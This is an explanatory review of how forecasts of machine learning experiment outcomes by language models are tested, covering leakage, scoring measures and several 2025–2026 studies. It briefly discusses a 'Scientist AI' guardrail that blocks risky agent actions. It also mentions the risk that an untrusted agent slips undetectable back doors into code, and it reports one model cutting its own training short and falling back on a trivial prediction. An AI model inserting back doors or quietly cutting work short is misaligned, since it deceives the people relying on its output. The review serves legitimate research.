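# Prospective tests of AI forecasts of machine learning experiment outcomes

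## Forecasting an experiment before its result is known

In a prospective test, a forecaster is given a description of an experiment and predicts the outcome without having seen it, and the tester then compares the prediction with the result. The forecaster may be a language model, a larger system built around one, a person, a group or a formula. In machine learning, the forecasts usually concern ordinary research questions, such as which of two training methods will score higher on a benchmark. Some newer tests concern alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

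Suppose a team has a language model that flatters its users. The team has four methods of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) that might reduce the flattery, but it has the resources to test only one. It gives descriptions of all four to a second model and asks which will work.

Nobody can score the answer to that question until the team defines "work". The team could ask for the probability that a method lowers the rate of flattering answers by more than a given margin. It could also ask which of two methods will lower the rate more (a pairwise forecast), or by how many points each will lower it (an effect forecast). In each case, the team has to decide beforehand how to measure the rate.

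In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will worsen a given failure mode, meaning a named kind of bad behaviour such as sycophancy or deception. For each failure mode, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. They sampled 20 responses per question and recorded how often the model picked the misaligned answer before and after fine-tuning. The outcome counts as "yes" only if the increase is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that the same model shows after fine-tuning on harmless data. Without the second condition, shifts too small to matter in the model's behaviour would count as failures. The forecasts are tested only against multiple-choice answers, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge are a stand-in for behaviour in open conversation.

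The team in the example will run only one method, so it can check only one of its four forecasts, and one result is very little evidence of how good the forecaster is. To judge the forecaster, the team needs many questions with known answers. The easiest source is finished experiments, but the forecaster may already have seen their results.

### Three grades of test

A language model may have read the relevant paper during training, a search tool may find it, or the wording of the question may hint at the answer. These are all forms of leakage, and tests fall into three grades according to how much leakage they prevent.

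A dated hold-out uses results published after the forecaster's knowledge cut-off, the stated end of its training data. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of research ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair did better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in every pair appeared after 1 June 2024, the cut-off of their base model, GPT-4.1. Their search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date. The model therefore could not simply have remembered the published result, provided the stated cut-off is right and the result did not circulate earlier in a draft or talk.

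That condition is hard to meet fully. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict the results of economic trials from researchers' preregistered plans. The results first became public in 2026, and Vivalt tested newer models only on the later ones. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures, excluded the affected papers, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the remaining papers. Vivalt acknowledges that some results may still have entered the training data.

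An unpublished hold-out uses finished experiments whose results were not yet public when the forecaster answered. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on one, made up of 35 ideas that other researchers had implemented for a separate study and never released. The system reached 63.6% accuracy on these, against 77% on the published pairs. Leakage in the published set could explain the gap, but so could easily the small number of unpublished ideas or the fact that an AI system wrote some of them.

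A forecaster cannot have memorised or looked up results that were never public, but the tester may know them. A tester who does can, without meaning to, word a question so that it favours the correct answer, drop awkward cases, or keep revising the prompt until the score looks good. Sometimes the prompt shows which grade a test belongs to. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) warns the forecaster in its prompt to infer nothing from "the fact that execution may already have happened".

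A sealed forecast is a prediction fixed in a record before anyone runs the experiment. Because no result exists yet, none can leak, and nobody can adjust the question or the prompt to suit it. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a paper on networks of language models, gives a small example in which the researchers themselves were the forecasters. On 23 August 2026, before their main group experiment, they saved a file predicting that a certain quantity would be 0.435, give or take 0.03, along with the criteria for judging the prediction. They kept the file's timestamp and its hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. No registry or other third party dated these local records, so a reader still has to trust the researchers about the order of events.

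Much of the work described as predicting results "before" an experiment belongs to the two hold-out grades. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, describe their subject as the impact of ideas before they are tried in training runs, but they asked five models to predict outcomes that had already been measured. The forecasts in *Alignment Forecasting* likewise concern models that the researchers fine-tuned to build the benchmark. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, come closer in one respect. They showed forecasters the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest, and they froze most of their test sets with hashes before evaluating any model, which prevents anyone from choosing questions that favor a particular model. But the runs were complete and their logs public, so the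 forecasts still came after the results were available.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes its own benchmark as retrospective. According to the paper, a stronger version would need to timestamp the model's weights, the prompts, the historical inputs and the forecasts before anyone collects the papers to be predicted, and then score the forecasts under a protocol declared in advance.

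Hold-out results are still evidence, because predicting a finished but secret experiment takes the same skill as predicting one that nobody has started, if nothing leaks and the tester has not tuned the questions. A sealed forecast removes most of the doubt about those two conditions, but it requires waiting for the experiment and paying for it. A team can still seal ten sets of forecasts and publish the best, or let a forecast that it has read influence how it runs the experiment.

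### The basic measures

Suppose the team found more money and ran five methods, A to E, after the forecaster had given each a probability of working. An outcome of 1 means the method worked.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

*Accuracy* is the share of forecasts that match the outcome. If a forecast above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the forecaster is right on four methods out of five, or 80%.

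The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs in the whole set, here 40%. It matters because a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 60% of the time. In the main test set of Chen and colleagues, the failure mode emerged in about 22% of cases, so always answering "no" would score about 78%. They therefore measured accuracy on a resampled set that was half "yes" and half "no".

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y over N cases, (1/N) Σ (p − y)², and lower is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.51, which gives a score of 0.102. Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, and always forecasting the base rate of 0.4 would score 0.24.

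*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the outcomes that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 should come true. Five cases are far too few to check it. A looser test is whether a forecaster is right more often when it says it is more confident. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, human experts rated how predictable each outcome was, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as that rating rose. The language models' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

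*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the outcome occurs than to cases where it doesn't. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher probability than a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The forecaster correctly orders all six such pairs in the table (A and B, each against C, D and E), so its AUROC is 1.0.

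A perfect ranking can still leave error, which here comes mostly from the 0.6 given to method C. The error can be much larger with the same ranking. If the forecaster had said 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, its AUROC would still be 1.0, but its Brier score would be about 0.55, worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 0.5 every time. The ranking is enough for a team that only wants to pick one method, but a team deciding whether any of the methods is worth running also needs the probabilities to be about right.

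Effect forecasts need other measures. *Rank correlation* compares the predicted order of the effects with the actual order, and equals 1 when they match. *R²*, as Bansal and colleagues use it, comes from a straight line fitted to predicted against actual effects, and is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual effects explain. If three methods lower flattery by 2, 4 and 6 points and a forecaster predicts 1, 2 and 3, both measures equal 1, although every forecast is half the true size. Only the slope of the line, 0.5, shows the error. Some papers define R² differently, as one minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared spread of the outcomes around their mean. The same three forecasts score −0.75 on that definition, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

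### What people want the tests for

One reason to forecast an experiment's result is to save compute. Bansal and colleagues point out that proposing ideas now takes little time and few resources, while training remains slow and many of the ideas do not improve the score. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, argues that a researcher who can predict a result accurately can skip the experiment and keep the budget for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. Forecasts can also save compute partway through a run. Zhao and colleagues observe that research agents now train every run to its end, whereas a human researcher looks at the settings and the start of the curve and stops unpromising runs. A forecaster used to save compute can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, since a mistake usually means a wasted run or a missed improvement.

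The other reason is to learn whether to trust a predictor about alignment measures that are hard to try. Some are too expensive to run in several versions. Trying others creates the outcome developers want to avoid. Chen and colleagues, for example, want forecasts partly so that developers can revise training data before a misaligned model exists. Measures meant for systems far more capable than today's can't be tried yet because those systems don't exist.

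*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a proposal that depends heavily on predictions of this last kind. It argues against building general AI agents, systems that plan and act in the world to reach goals, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both parts would keep explicit track of uncertainty.

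Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system. The first is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds some threshold. The second is as a general scientific tool that holds several competing theories at once and suggests the experiments most likely to tell them apart, which humans would then carry out or simulate. The third, which bears most directly on alignment, is research on AI itself. Human scientists would use the system to help work out whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. Bengio and colleagues consider trust the crucial advantage here, because an untrusted agent asked for the same help might supply code with back doors that its users could not detect.

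LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since tried to justify that trust formally. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The predictor's answers depend on its data, its prior assumptions and the kind of model it is, and never on the consequences of giving those answers. This requires that training never reward a prediction for its consequences. The paper proves that such training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are. In its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero presents it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it expects the Scientist AI to speed up research in fields that include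 AI safety. The system was still in development in late July 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

The safety argument covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes, which a predictor can make when it has too little data or compute, or bad prior assumptions. Such mistakes are likely in advice about a new alignment method, since the method may resemble little in the data. Scoring the predictor's forecasts against outcomes could expose these mistakes where a proof that it has no hidden goals would not, at least for methods that are practical to test. It is harder to determine how much that record shows about the predictor's accuracy on untested methods.

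## Asking which of two methods will do better

Much of the evidence about forecasters in machine learning comes from pairwise forecasts, in which the forecaster picks which of two methods will do better. These are the easiest forecasts to mark, because the pick is either right or wrong. Different pairs also don't need a common scale. One pair can compare two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training) by success rate, the next can compare two training methods by error rate, and both answers still count towards one accuracy figure. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) asked only which of two programs would do better because, in early trials, language models were unreliable at predicting the score a program would reach.

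A pairwise answer leaves out the size of the difference. Suppose method A lowers the rate of flattering answers by 12 points. The correct forecast is "A" whether method B lowers the rate by 11 points or raises it by 5. If neither method helps, the correct answer is the one that does less harm, so a team could follow a perfect forecaster and end up with a useless method. Comparing each method with making no change would catch that case, but it wouldn't show whether an improvement was large enough to justify using the method.

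Testers also tend to remove ties and near-ties. Foster and colleagues dropped pairs whose normalised scores differed by less than 0.01, because a gap that small can come from chance variation between runs. This makes the labels more reliable, but many changes to a training method make almost no difference, so a team choosing among real proposals will often face such pairs. The forecaster will probably be less accurate on them than its test score suggests, though a wrong choice will also matter less.

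### Turning published papers into questions

Wen and colleagues took their questions from papers at ten conferences on language, machine learning, vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the extraction, identifying each paper's research goal (a set of benchmarks, each with a metric), the competing ideas and their scores. It then summarised each idea, under instructions to leave out all results.

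A paper usually explains its own method at length and gives only a few lines to its baselines, the existing methods it compares that method with. A forecaster could use the difference in detail to tell which method is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues therefore summarized each baseline from its original paper and discarded baselines whose original paper they could not find.

Wen and colleagues paired ideas only within a single paper. Two papers may run the same method with different settings or data preparation, so a comparison across papers can reflect those differences instead of the ideas. They labeled each pair by majority vote over benchmarks, so an idea that did better on four out of five won the pair. They removed ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

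Sixteen students of computer science or electronic engineering then checked the test pairs against the papers. The most common mistake was getting the direction of a metric wrong. For example, a high attack success rate is a good result in a paper on attacks but a bad one in a paper on defences. Annotators earned $5 for each annotation but lost $3 if a colleague found an error in it, and the colleague gained $3. The share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking, each on 400 randomly chosen pairs.

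The result was 6,000 training pairs from before 1 June 2024 and 1,585 test pairs. The students checked only the test pairs. Wen and colleagues give the same two counts in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version.

### Why the order of the two ideas matters

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the test pairs, even though Wen and colleagues had picked the best of ten prompts and let the model use their search tool. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly higher. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of the training pairs raised its score to 77.0%.

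Wen and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning do no better than random guessing. That conclusion depends on what random guessing would score under their marking rule. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so Wen and colleagues asked about every pair of ideas twice, once in each order. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the winner both times.

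Under this rule, guessers with no skill at all can get very different scores:

| Guesser with no skill | Same choice in both orders | Score under the swap rule | Score if a flip earns half a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the idea shown first | never | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a new coin for each question | half the time | 25% | 50% |
| Picks by something unrelated to the result and ignores the order | always | 50% | 50% |

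The coin-tosser has to be right twice, which happens with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The guesser in the last row has to be right only once, because its second answer always repeats its first.

A forecaster's score under the swap rule is c × a, where c is the share of pairs on which it makes the same choice in both orders and a is its accuracy on those pairs. A model could score 52% by never flipping and being right 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance, or by flipping on 30% of the pairs and being right on 74% of the rest. Wen and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4.1 flipped, so readers cannot tell which case describes it better.

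Giving half a mark for a flip removes the ambiguity, as the last column shows. The half-mark score is the accuracy a user would get by asking once, with the two methods in random order. By this measure, GPT-4.1 with a prompt would score between 52% (if it never flipped) and 76% (if every error was a flip), and the fine-tuned version between 77% and 88.5%. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but some of the reported 25-point gain may come from the model learning to ignore the order. A tester who uses the swap rule should publish c alongside the score.

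Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, mark answers in the same way and give 25% as the score for random guessing. When they ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without training it or letting it reason first, it scored 2.7%. The model most likely chose the idea in the same position almost every time, since bad judgement about the ideas could hardly produce a score that low.

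### The experts' scores

Wen and colleagues tested how hard the task is for people, using 45 test pairs from five topics in language processing. Five researchers with relevant experience judged the pairs in each topic, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote picked the better method in 48.9% of pairs, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system.

Those percentages correspond to 22 and 29 of the 45 pairs, a difference small enough to need a confidence interval. The experts answered each pair once, so they would have scored 50% by guessing, while the swap rule can only have lowered the system's score. However, the system, unlike the experts, had trained on thousands of pairs in exactly this format.

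Wen and colleagues also selected the best of the five experts on each topic, based on their results on the same 45 pairs. Together, these experts got 27 pairs right (60.0%). Choosing them after seeing the results inflates that figure, since one of five guessers will usually do well by luck. The system still got two more pairs right than they did.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the similar rate of agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote helps to form the majority, and five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. So the experts shared little judgement about these pairs, and a majority vote could improve little on their individual accuracy.

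### Has the model learned to spot the paper's own method?

Researchers seldom publish a method that lost to its baselines. If most pairs compare a paper's proposed method with a baseline, and the proposed method nearly always wins, a forecaster can score well by identifying which idea is the new proposal, without judging whether it is any good. Fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs built in the same way gives a model many chances to learn this shortcut, which would not help a team compare two proposals of its own.

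Describing every baseline from its original paper removes one cue, but others remain. For instance, a new method often builds on an older one, and its description may show this. GPT-4.1 may also recognise the baseline, but not the newer idea, from its training data.

A stress test on recency is the best evidence that the model doesn't simply favor a paper's own method. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs into three groups, depending on whether the newer idea won, the older idea won, or the two had appeared within three months of each other. A paper's own method is normally the newest in it, so a model using this shortcut would be nearly always right in the first group and nearly always wrong in the second. Accuracy differed little between the groups, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain most of the 77%.

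They tested two other cues by hand. The system slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions. Adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the losing idea's description did not mislead it much. This suggests that prestige has little influence on its predictions, but it has little bearing on the own-method shortcut.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model look for cues they might have missed. The model compared small batches of ideas that the system had preferred with ideas it had rejected, and proposed 500 descriptions of how they differed, of which 289 were usable. For each of these, the researchers compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the winner had more of the feature, so that following the cue would have given the right answer, with its accuracy on the remaining pairs. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on the first group and 68.5% on the second. For 34 of the 289 cues, accuracy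 on the second group was below 62%. Typical examples were preferences for more complex ideas and for ideas specialised to one task or domain.

An average drop of 13 points is a moderate bias in the direction the objection predicts, since a paper's own method is often the more elaborate and specialised of the two. The system was still right on well over half of the pairs where each cue was misleading. However, each test examines only one cue, so a model that combined several weak signs that a method is the new proposal could pass most of the tests.

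Wen and colleagues also report that fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, and they argue that a trivial shortcut would have helped it more. This rules out crude cues such as length. It is weaker evidence against the own-method shortcut, because GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ends in September 2021 and so lacks information about which methods had become standard baselines by 2023. Without that information, the model might fail both to identify the newly proposed method and to judge whether it does better.

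The unpublished hold-out should have been free of the problem, because the researchers who implemented its ideas recorded the results whether or not an idea worked. Wen and colleagues paired each new idea with its baseline. After removing ties they had 33 pairs, so the system's 63.6% accuracy means it chose correctly in 21. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 did, always choosing the new idea would have scored just as well.

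Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features. Anyone with the data could easily check for an effect of paper selection by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the paper's own method lost and for pairs of two baselines. Until someone publishes that breakdown, 77% is best read as the accuracy on comparisons that reached a conference paper, with an unknown part of it due to how papers are selected.

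### Pairs from public leaderboards

Mule and colleagues built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results until it shut down. Each pair compares two methods on one benchmark, so the winner is decided by a single result rather than by a vote over several benchmarks. Most leaderboard entries are some paper's own method, which makes the own-method shortcut much less useful. But the pairs compare methods from different papers, so a method may have won because its developers used a bigger model or tuned it more carefully.

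They kept only pairs whose scores were roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart on their leaderboard, so even the hardest group has no pairs with nearly equal scores. Fine-tuning on the outcomes raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1% on 869 test pairs, under the same swap rule. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, reached 61.1% when allowed to reason at length.

Mule and colleagues matched Wen and colleagues' 77% with a far smaller model, but their main test is weaker evidence than a test on later ideas would be, because the training and test sets cover the same years. Although no idea appears in both sets, the test papers may have been in the models' training data before fine-tuning, and the training pairs could show which families of methods were winning in a given year.

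They also ran two tests further from the training data. One used 705 pairs with results from 2024 or later, from fields outside language processing such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. The fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped to 45.7%, while GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Some drop was likely because the test included pairs with close results, but the fine-tuned model also lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5.

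On Wen and colleagues' test data, the best version of the small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored when prompted with retrieval. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77.0%, is the fairer comparison. That comparison is inexact, because the copy of the test set that Mule and colleagues received had 1,750 pairs instead of 1,585. Qwen3-8B came out in 2025, so its training data may include some of the papers used in the test.

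Mule and colleagues had trained that best version to write out its reasoning before answering. As training went on, its explanations got shorter, and it often justified a choice by calling the idea "more recent", although the descriptions included no dates. Its stated reasons may not reflect how it decides, but nearly all of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. Mule and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data and to newer ideas often being better. They may well be right, but a preference for newer ideas can't help a team choose between two ideas from the same month.

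The same study also appears under the title *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, with the same number of pairs and the same scores, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

### Choosing between programs before running them

Research agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own experiments, provide pairs of methods that no publication process has filtered. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 895 programs that two such agents wrote for 26 tasks in MLE-bench, a set of machine learning engineering competitions. Pairing programs for the same task gave 18,438 comparisons. The forecaster received the task, the code of both programs and a report describing the data, and had to predict which program would score higher.

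Neither program in a pair is anybody's proposed method, so the own-method shortcut doesn't apply. Zheng and colleagues also put the winner first in half of the pairs, so any guess made without looking at the programs has an expected accuracy of 50%. Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 61.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 58.8%. A rule that always picked the more complex program scored 50.8%. The models' scores are much lower than 77% but easier to interpret, and they indicate that the models had some skill but not a great deal.

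Some of that skill came from matching the program to the data. With only the code and task description, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7%. Adding a written report on the data raised its score to 61.3%, while adding a report on irrelevant data made almost no difference.

Running both programs does not always identify the better one either. An agent normally judges a program by its validation score, measured on data held back from training, and the program with the better validation score did better on the real test in only 72.2% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions, which took seconds, therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as running both programs for hours did.

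This level of pairwise skill is of limited use for picking the best of many candidates. When ranking five programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A team with a long list of ideas could still use such a forecaster to improve its odds of picking the best one, but it would miss the best idea more often than not.

A wrong choice can mean that the forecaster mispredicted what a program would do, or that it predicted this correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a way to tell these errors apart. A judge compares the same four programs in pairs under three conditions, seeing the code alone, the output that another model predicts for each program, or the real output. If the real output helps and the predicted output doesn't, the prediction is the weak point. The researchers record each choice before they read any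 final test grades, so they can't adjust the selection rules to fit them.

### What newer models do

Wen and colleagues tested models available by the first half of 2025. Mule and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 and Zheng and colleagues' results also concern models from 2025. Rerunning the original test on current models would not reliably show whether forecasting has improved, because the papers used in the test are now old enough to be in the models' training data.

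Foster and colleagues tested more recent models on 1,000 pairs of programs from a research agent's earlier runs. Both programs in a pair were revisions of the same parent program, and the forecaster also saw the scores of programs that the agent had already run. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 64.7% and 67.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The two 2026 models therefore beat GPT-5 by less than three points, if at all. When one model read the reasoning of all three before deciding, it scored 69.4%.

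The question in this test differs slightly from the others because a program counted as the winner if it, or any later program descended from it, reached the higher test score. Foster and colleagues wanted to reward promising starts as well as immediate results. They acknowledge that the label is biased, because the agent spent more time developing programs that scored well early.

Accuracy rose much further when the forecaster could run small experiments, such as training on part of the data or for fewer rounds. With GPT-5, it reached 78.5% with a limit of five minutes, 82.8% with thirty minutes, and 84.0% with four hours. Five minutes of testing improved accuracy far more than switching between the three models did. These forecasts draw on experimental results as well as a description, so they are possible only for interventions that someone can test at small scale with little compute.

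## Asking how large an effect will be

Effect forecasts predict the size of a difference, which pairwise forecasts leave out. They are harder to score because tasks use different scales. An error of 0.01 matters a lot on a task measured by AUROC, but hardly at all on one measured by the average error in predicted taxi fares, in dollars. Bansal and colleagues put their tasks on one scale by dividing each change by σ, the standard deviation of the changes all the tested ideas produced on the same task. They reversed the sign for measures where lower is better, so a positive change is always an improvement.

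In one example, adding a second model to a program that identifies authors lowered its log loss (a penalty for putting low probability on the right answer) from 0.432 to 0.361. If σ on that task were 0.05, this improvement of 0.071 would be +1.4σ. They divided the predicted changes by the same σ.

This scale has drawbacks. One disastrous idea can raise σ so much that every other change on the task looks tiny. If no idea changes the score much, a gain of 1σ may be too small to matter. To convert a forecast from σ to points, a team also needs to know σ for its own task, so it must already have run several experiments there.

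### A test on 269 ideas

Bansal and colleagues chose eight tasks from MLE-bench and, for each, a working program that would rank near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. Each model implemented its own ideas. This produced 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. The researchers dropped 19 ideas because a run failed or a forecaster gave no usable answer.

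They wanted failures as well as successes, so they asked the models for some ideas that would improve the score and an equal number that would worsen it but still look like something a competent researcher might propose. The models often got the direction wrong. Of the ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's did, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Between 15% and 27% of the ideas meant to worsen the score improved it.

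Five models then made forecasts: the three that had proposed the ideas, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3. For each idea, the forecaster was given the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed change with its code, then predicted the new score. The results had never been public, so this is an unpublished hold-out, but the competitions are old and the forecasters' training data may have included accounts of what worked in them.

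| Forecaster | R² | Right about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Going by the shares above, about 43% of all the ideas improved the score, so always answering "worse" would be right up to 57% of the time. All five models predicted direction more accurately than that. But a rule based only on whether the proposer was trying to help or to harm would be right about 74% of the time, more often than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and slightly less often than GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster could therefore do fairly well by recognising which ideas their proposers expected to fail, without judging how the ideas would interact with the data.

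A research agent normally proposes only ideas that it expects to help. The effects of those ideas probably vary less and are harder to tell apart. Someone who always answered "better" would have been right about 88% of Fable 5.1's attempts to improve the score, so a forecaster would have to beat that rate to add anything on direction. Bansal and colleagues do not report R² for only the ideas meant to help, which would be more useful to a team choosing among its own proposals.

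Many changes were also smaller than 0.25σ either way, and their direction may depend on how the data happened to be split. All five models were right more often when the researchers left out these small changes.

### Variation between tasks

R² varied widely between tasks, which the pooled figures don't show. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for experiments on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for those on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Opus 5.5 did worst on the two image tasks.

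Each task contributed only about 34 ideas, so a few large changes can determine its R². In a task to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, one idea was to add a column showing whether the giver's username was known. This raised the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, presumably because a known username is a very strong sign that somebody gave a pizza. Kimi K3 had predicted a drop of 0.54σ. A forecaster's prediction for an idea like this is weak evidence of how well it judges ordinary changes.

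When asked to worsen the dog breed program, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The score rose by 1.00σ, although Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of 1.29σ.

### What helped the forecasters

More reasoning helped the three strongest models but made little difference to the other two. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The gain is clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

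Bansal and colleagues also varied what the forecaster could read. Removing the code lowered R² for the three strongest models. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error. The only clear exception was Opus 5.5's total gain from the idea alone to the fullest prompt. The forecasters saw the code in the main results, so those results apply to a team that has already implemented an idea and is deciding whether to run it. Forecasts based on a proposal alone would probably be somewhat less accurate.

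If an idea's result depended heavily on who wrote the code, nobody could forecast it from the idea's description. To test for this, the researchers had Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 implement each other's ideas as well as their own on three tasks. The two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of 66 ideas, and exactly the same for 25. That is reassuring, but many ideas barely change the score whoever implements them, so agreement within 0.25σ is easy to reach. Large differences arose when an idea left choices open, such as which extra data to use, or when one version failed. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped training early and fell back on a trivial prediction.

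Bansal and colleagues also checked for self-preference, since three of the models were forecasting results for their own ideas as well as others'. For each of these ideas, they measured how far the proposing model's forecast lay above its usual line and compared this with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea. On average, the models were only 0.01σ more optimistic about their own ideas (95% interval −0.06σ to +0.08σ).

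### How much a team gains by following the ranking

R² is hard to interpret as a measure of usefulness, so Bansal and colleagues translate it using the rule that a team that runs the forecaster's top-ranked idea gets, on average, √R² of the gain it would have got from the best idea. For Opus 5.5, this share is √0.49, or 70%. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reach 64% and 62%, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 reach only 42% and 36%.

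The paper states the rule without deriving it, but the derivation takes only a few steps. It standardizes forecasts and outcomes by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and it uses r for the correlation between them, so r² = R². It assumes that r is positive and that the two variables follow a joint normal distribution.

1. Among ideas with a forecast of x, the average outcome is then r × x.
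2. The highest of n forecasts lies on average some distance m above the mean. This distance depends only on n and is about 1.54 for ten ideas.
3. The idea with the highest forecast therefore has an average outcome of r × m.
4. The outcomes follow the same kind of distribution, so the best of the n outcomes lies on average m above the mean.
5. The ratio of the two is r × m / m = r, which is √R².

With ten ideas, the best would beat the average by about 1.54σ, and Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would beat the average by about 1.08σ. Opus 5.5 may often miss the best idea and still capture most of the gain, because its top-ranked idea is usually good.

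This rule measures gain relative to the average idea, which may make the program worse. If the average idea lowers the score by 1σ, the best of ten would improve on the current program by 0.54σ, but the idea the forecaster ranks highest would improve on it by only 0.08σ, which is 15% of the available improvement instead of 70%.

Using the rule also requires knowing the R² for the task. For GPT-6 Astra, the share would be 90% on the tabular task and 14% on leaf classification, and a team starting on a new task doesn't know which of the two it resembles. Most outcomes in this dataset also lie near zero and a few are very large, so their distribution is not close to normal. The percentages are therefore rough guides.

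The forecasters also look worse than they are because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. The idea with the highest measured score may owe part of its lead to luck. No forecaster could predict that part, and a team that reran the idea would not get it again.

### Do the models underestimate large effects?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much ideas change the score. They base this on the slope of a line fitted to the predictions as a function of the outcomes, and they treat a slope of 1 as showing that predictions are the right size. The slope for Opus 5.5 is 0.61, so for ideas that improved the score by 2σ, the model predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average.

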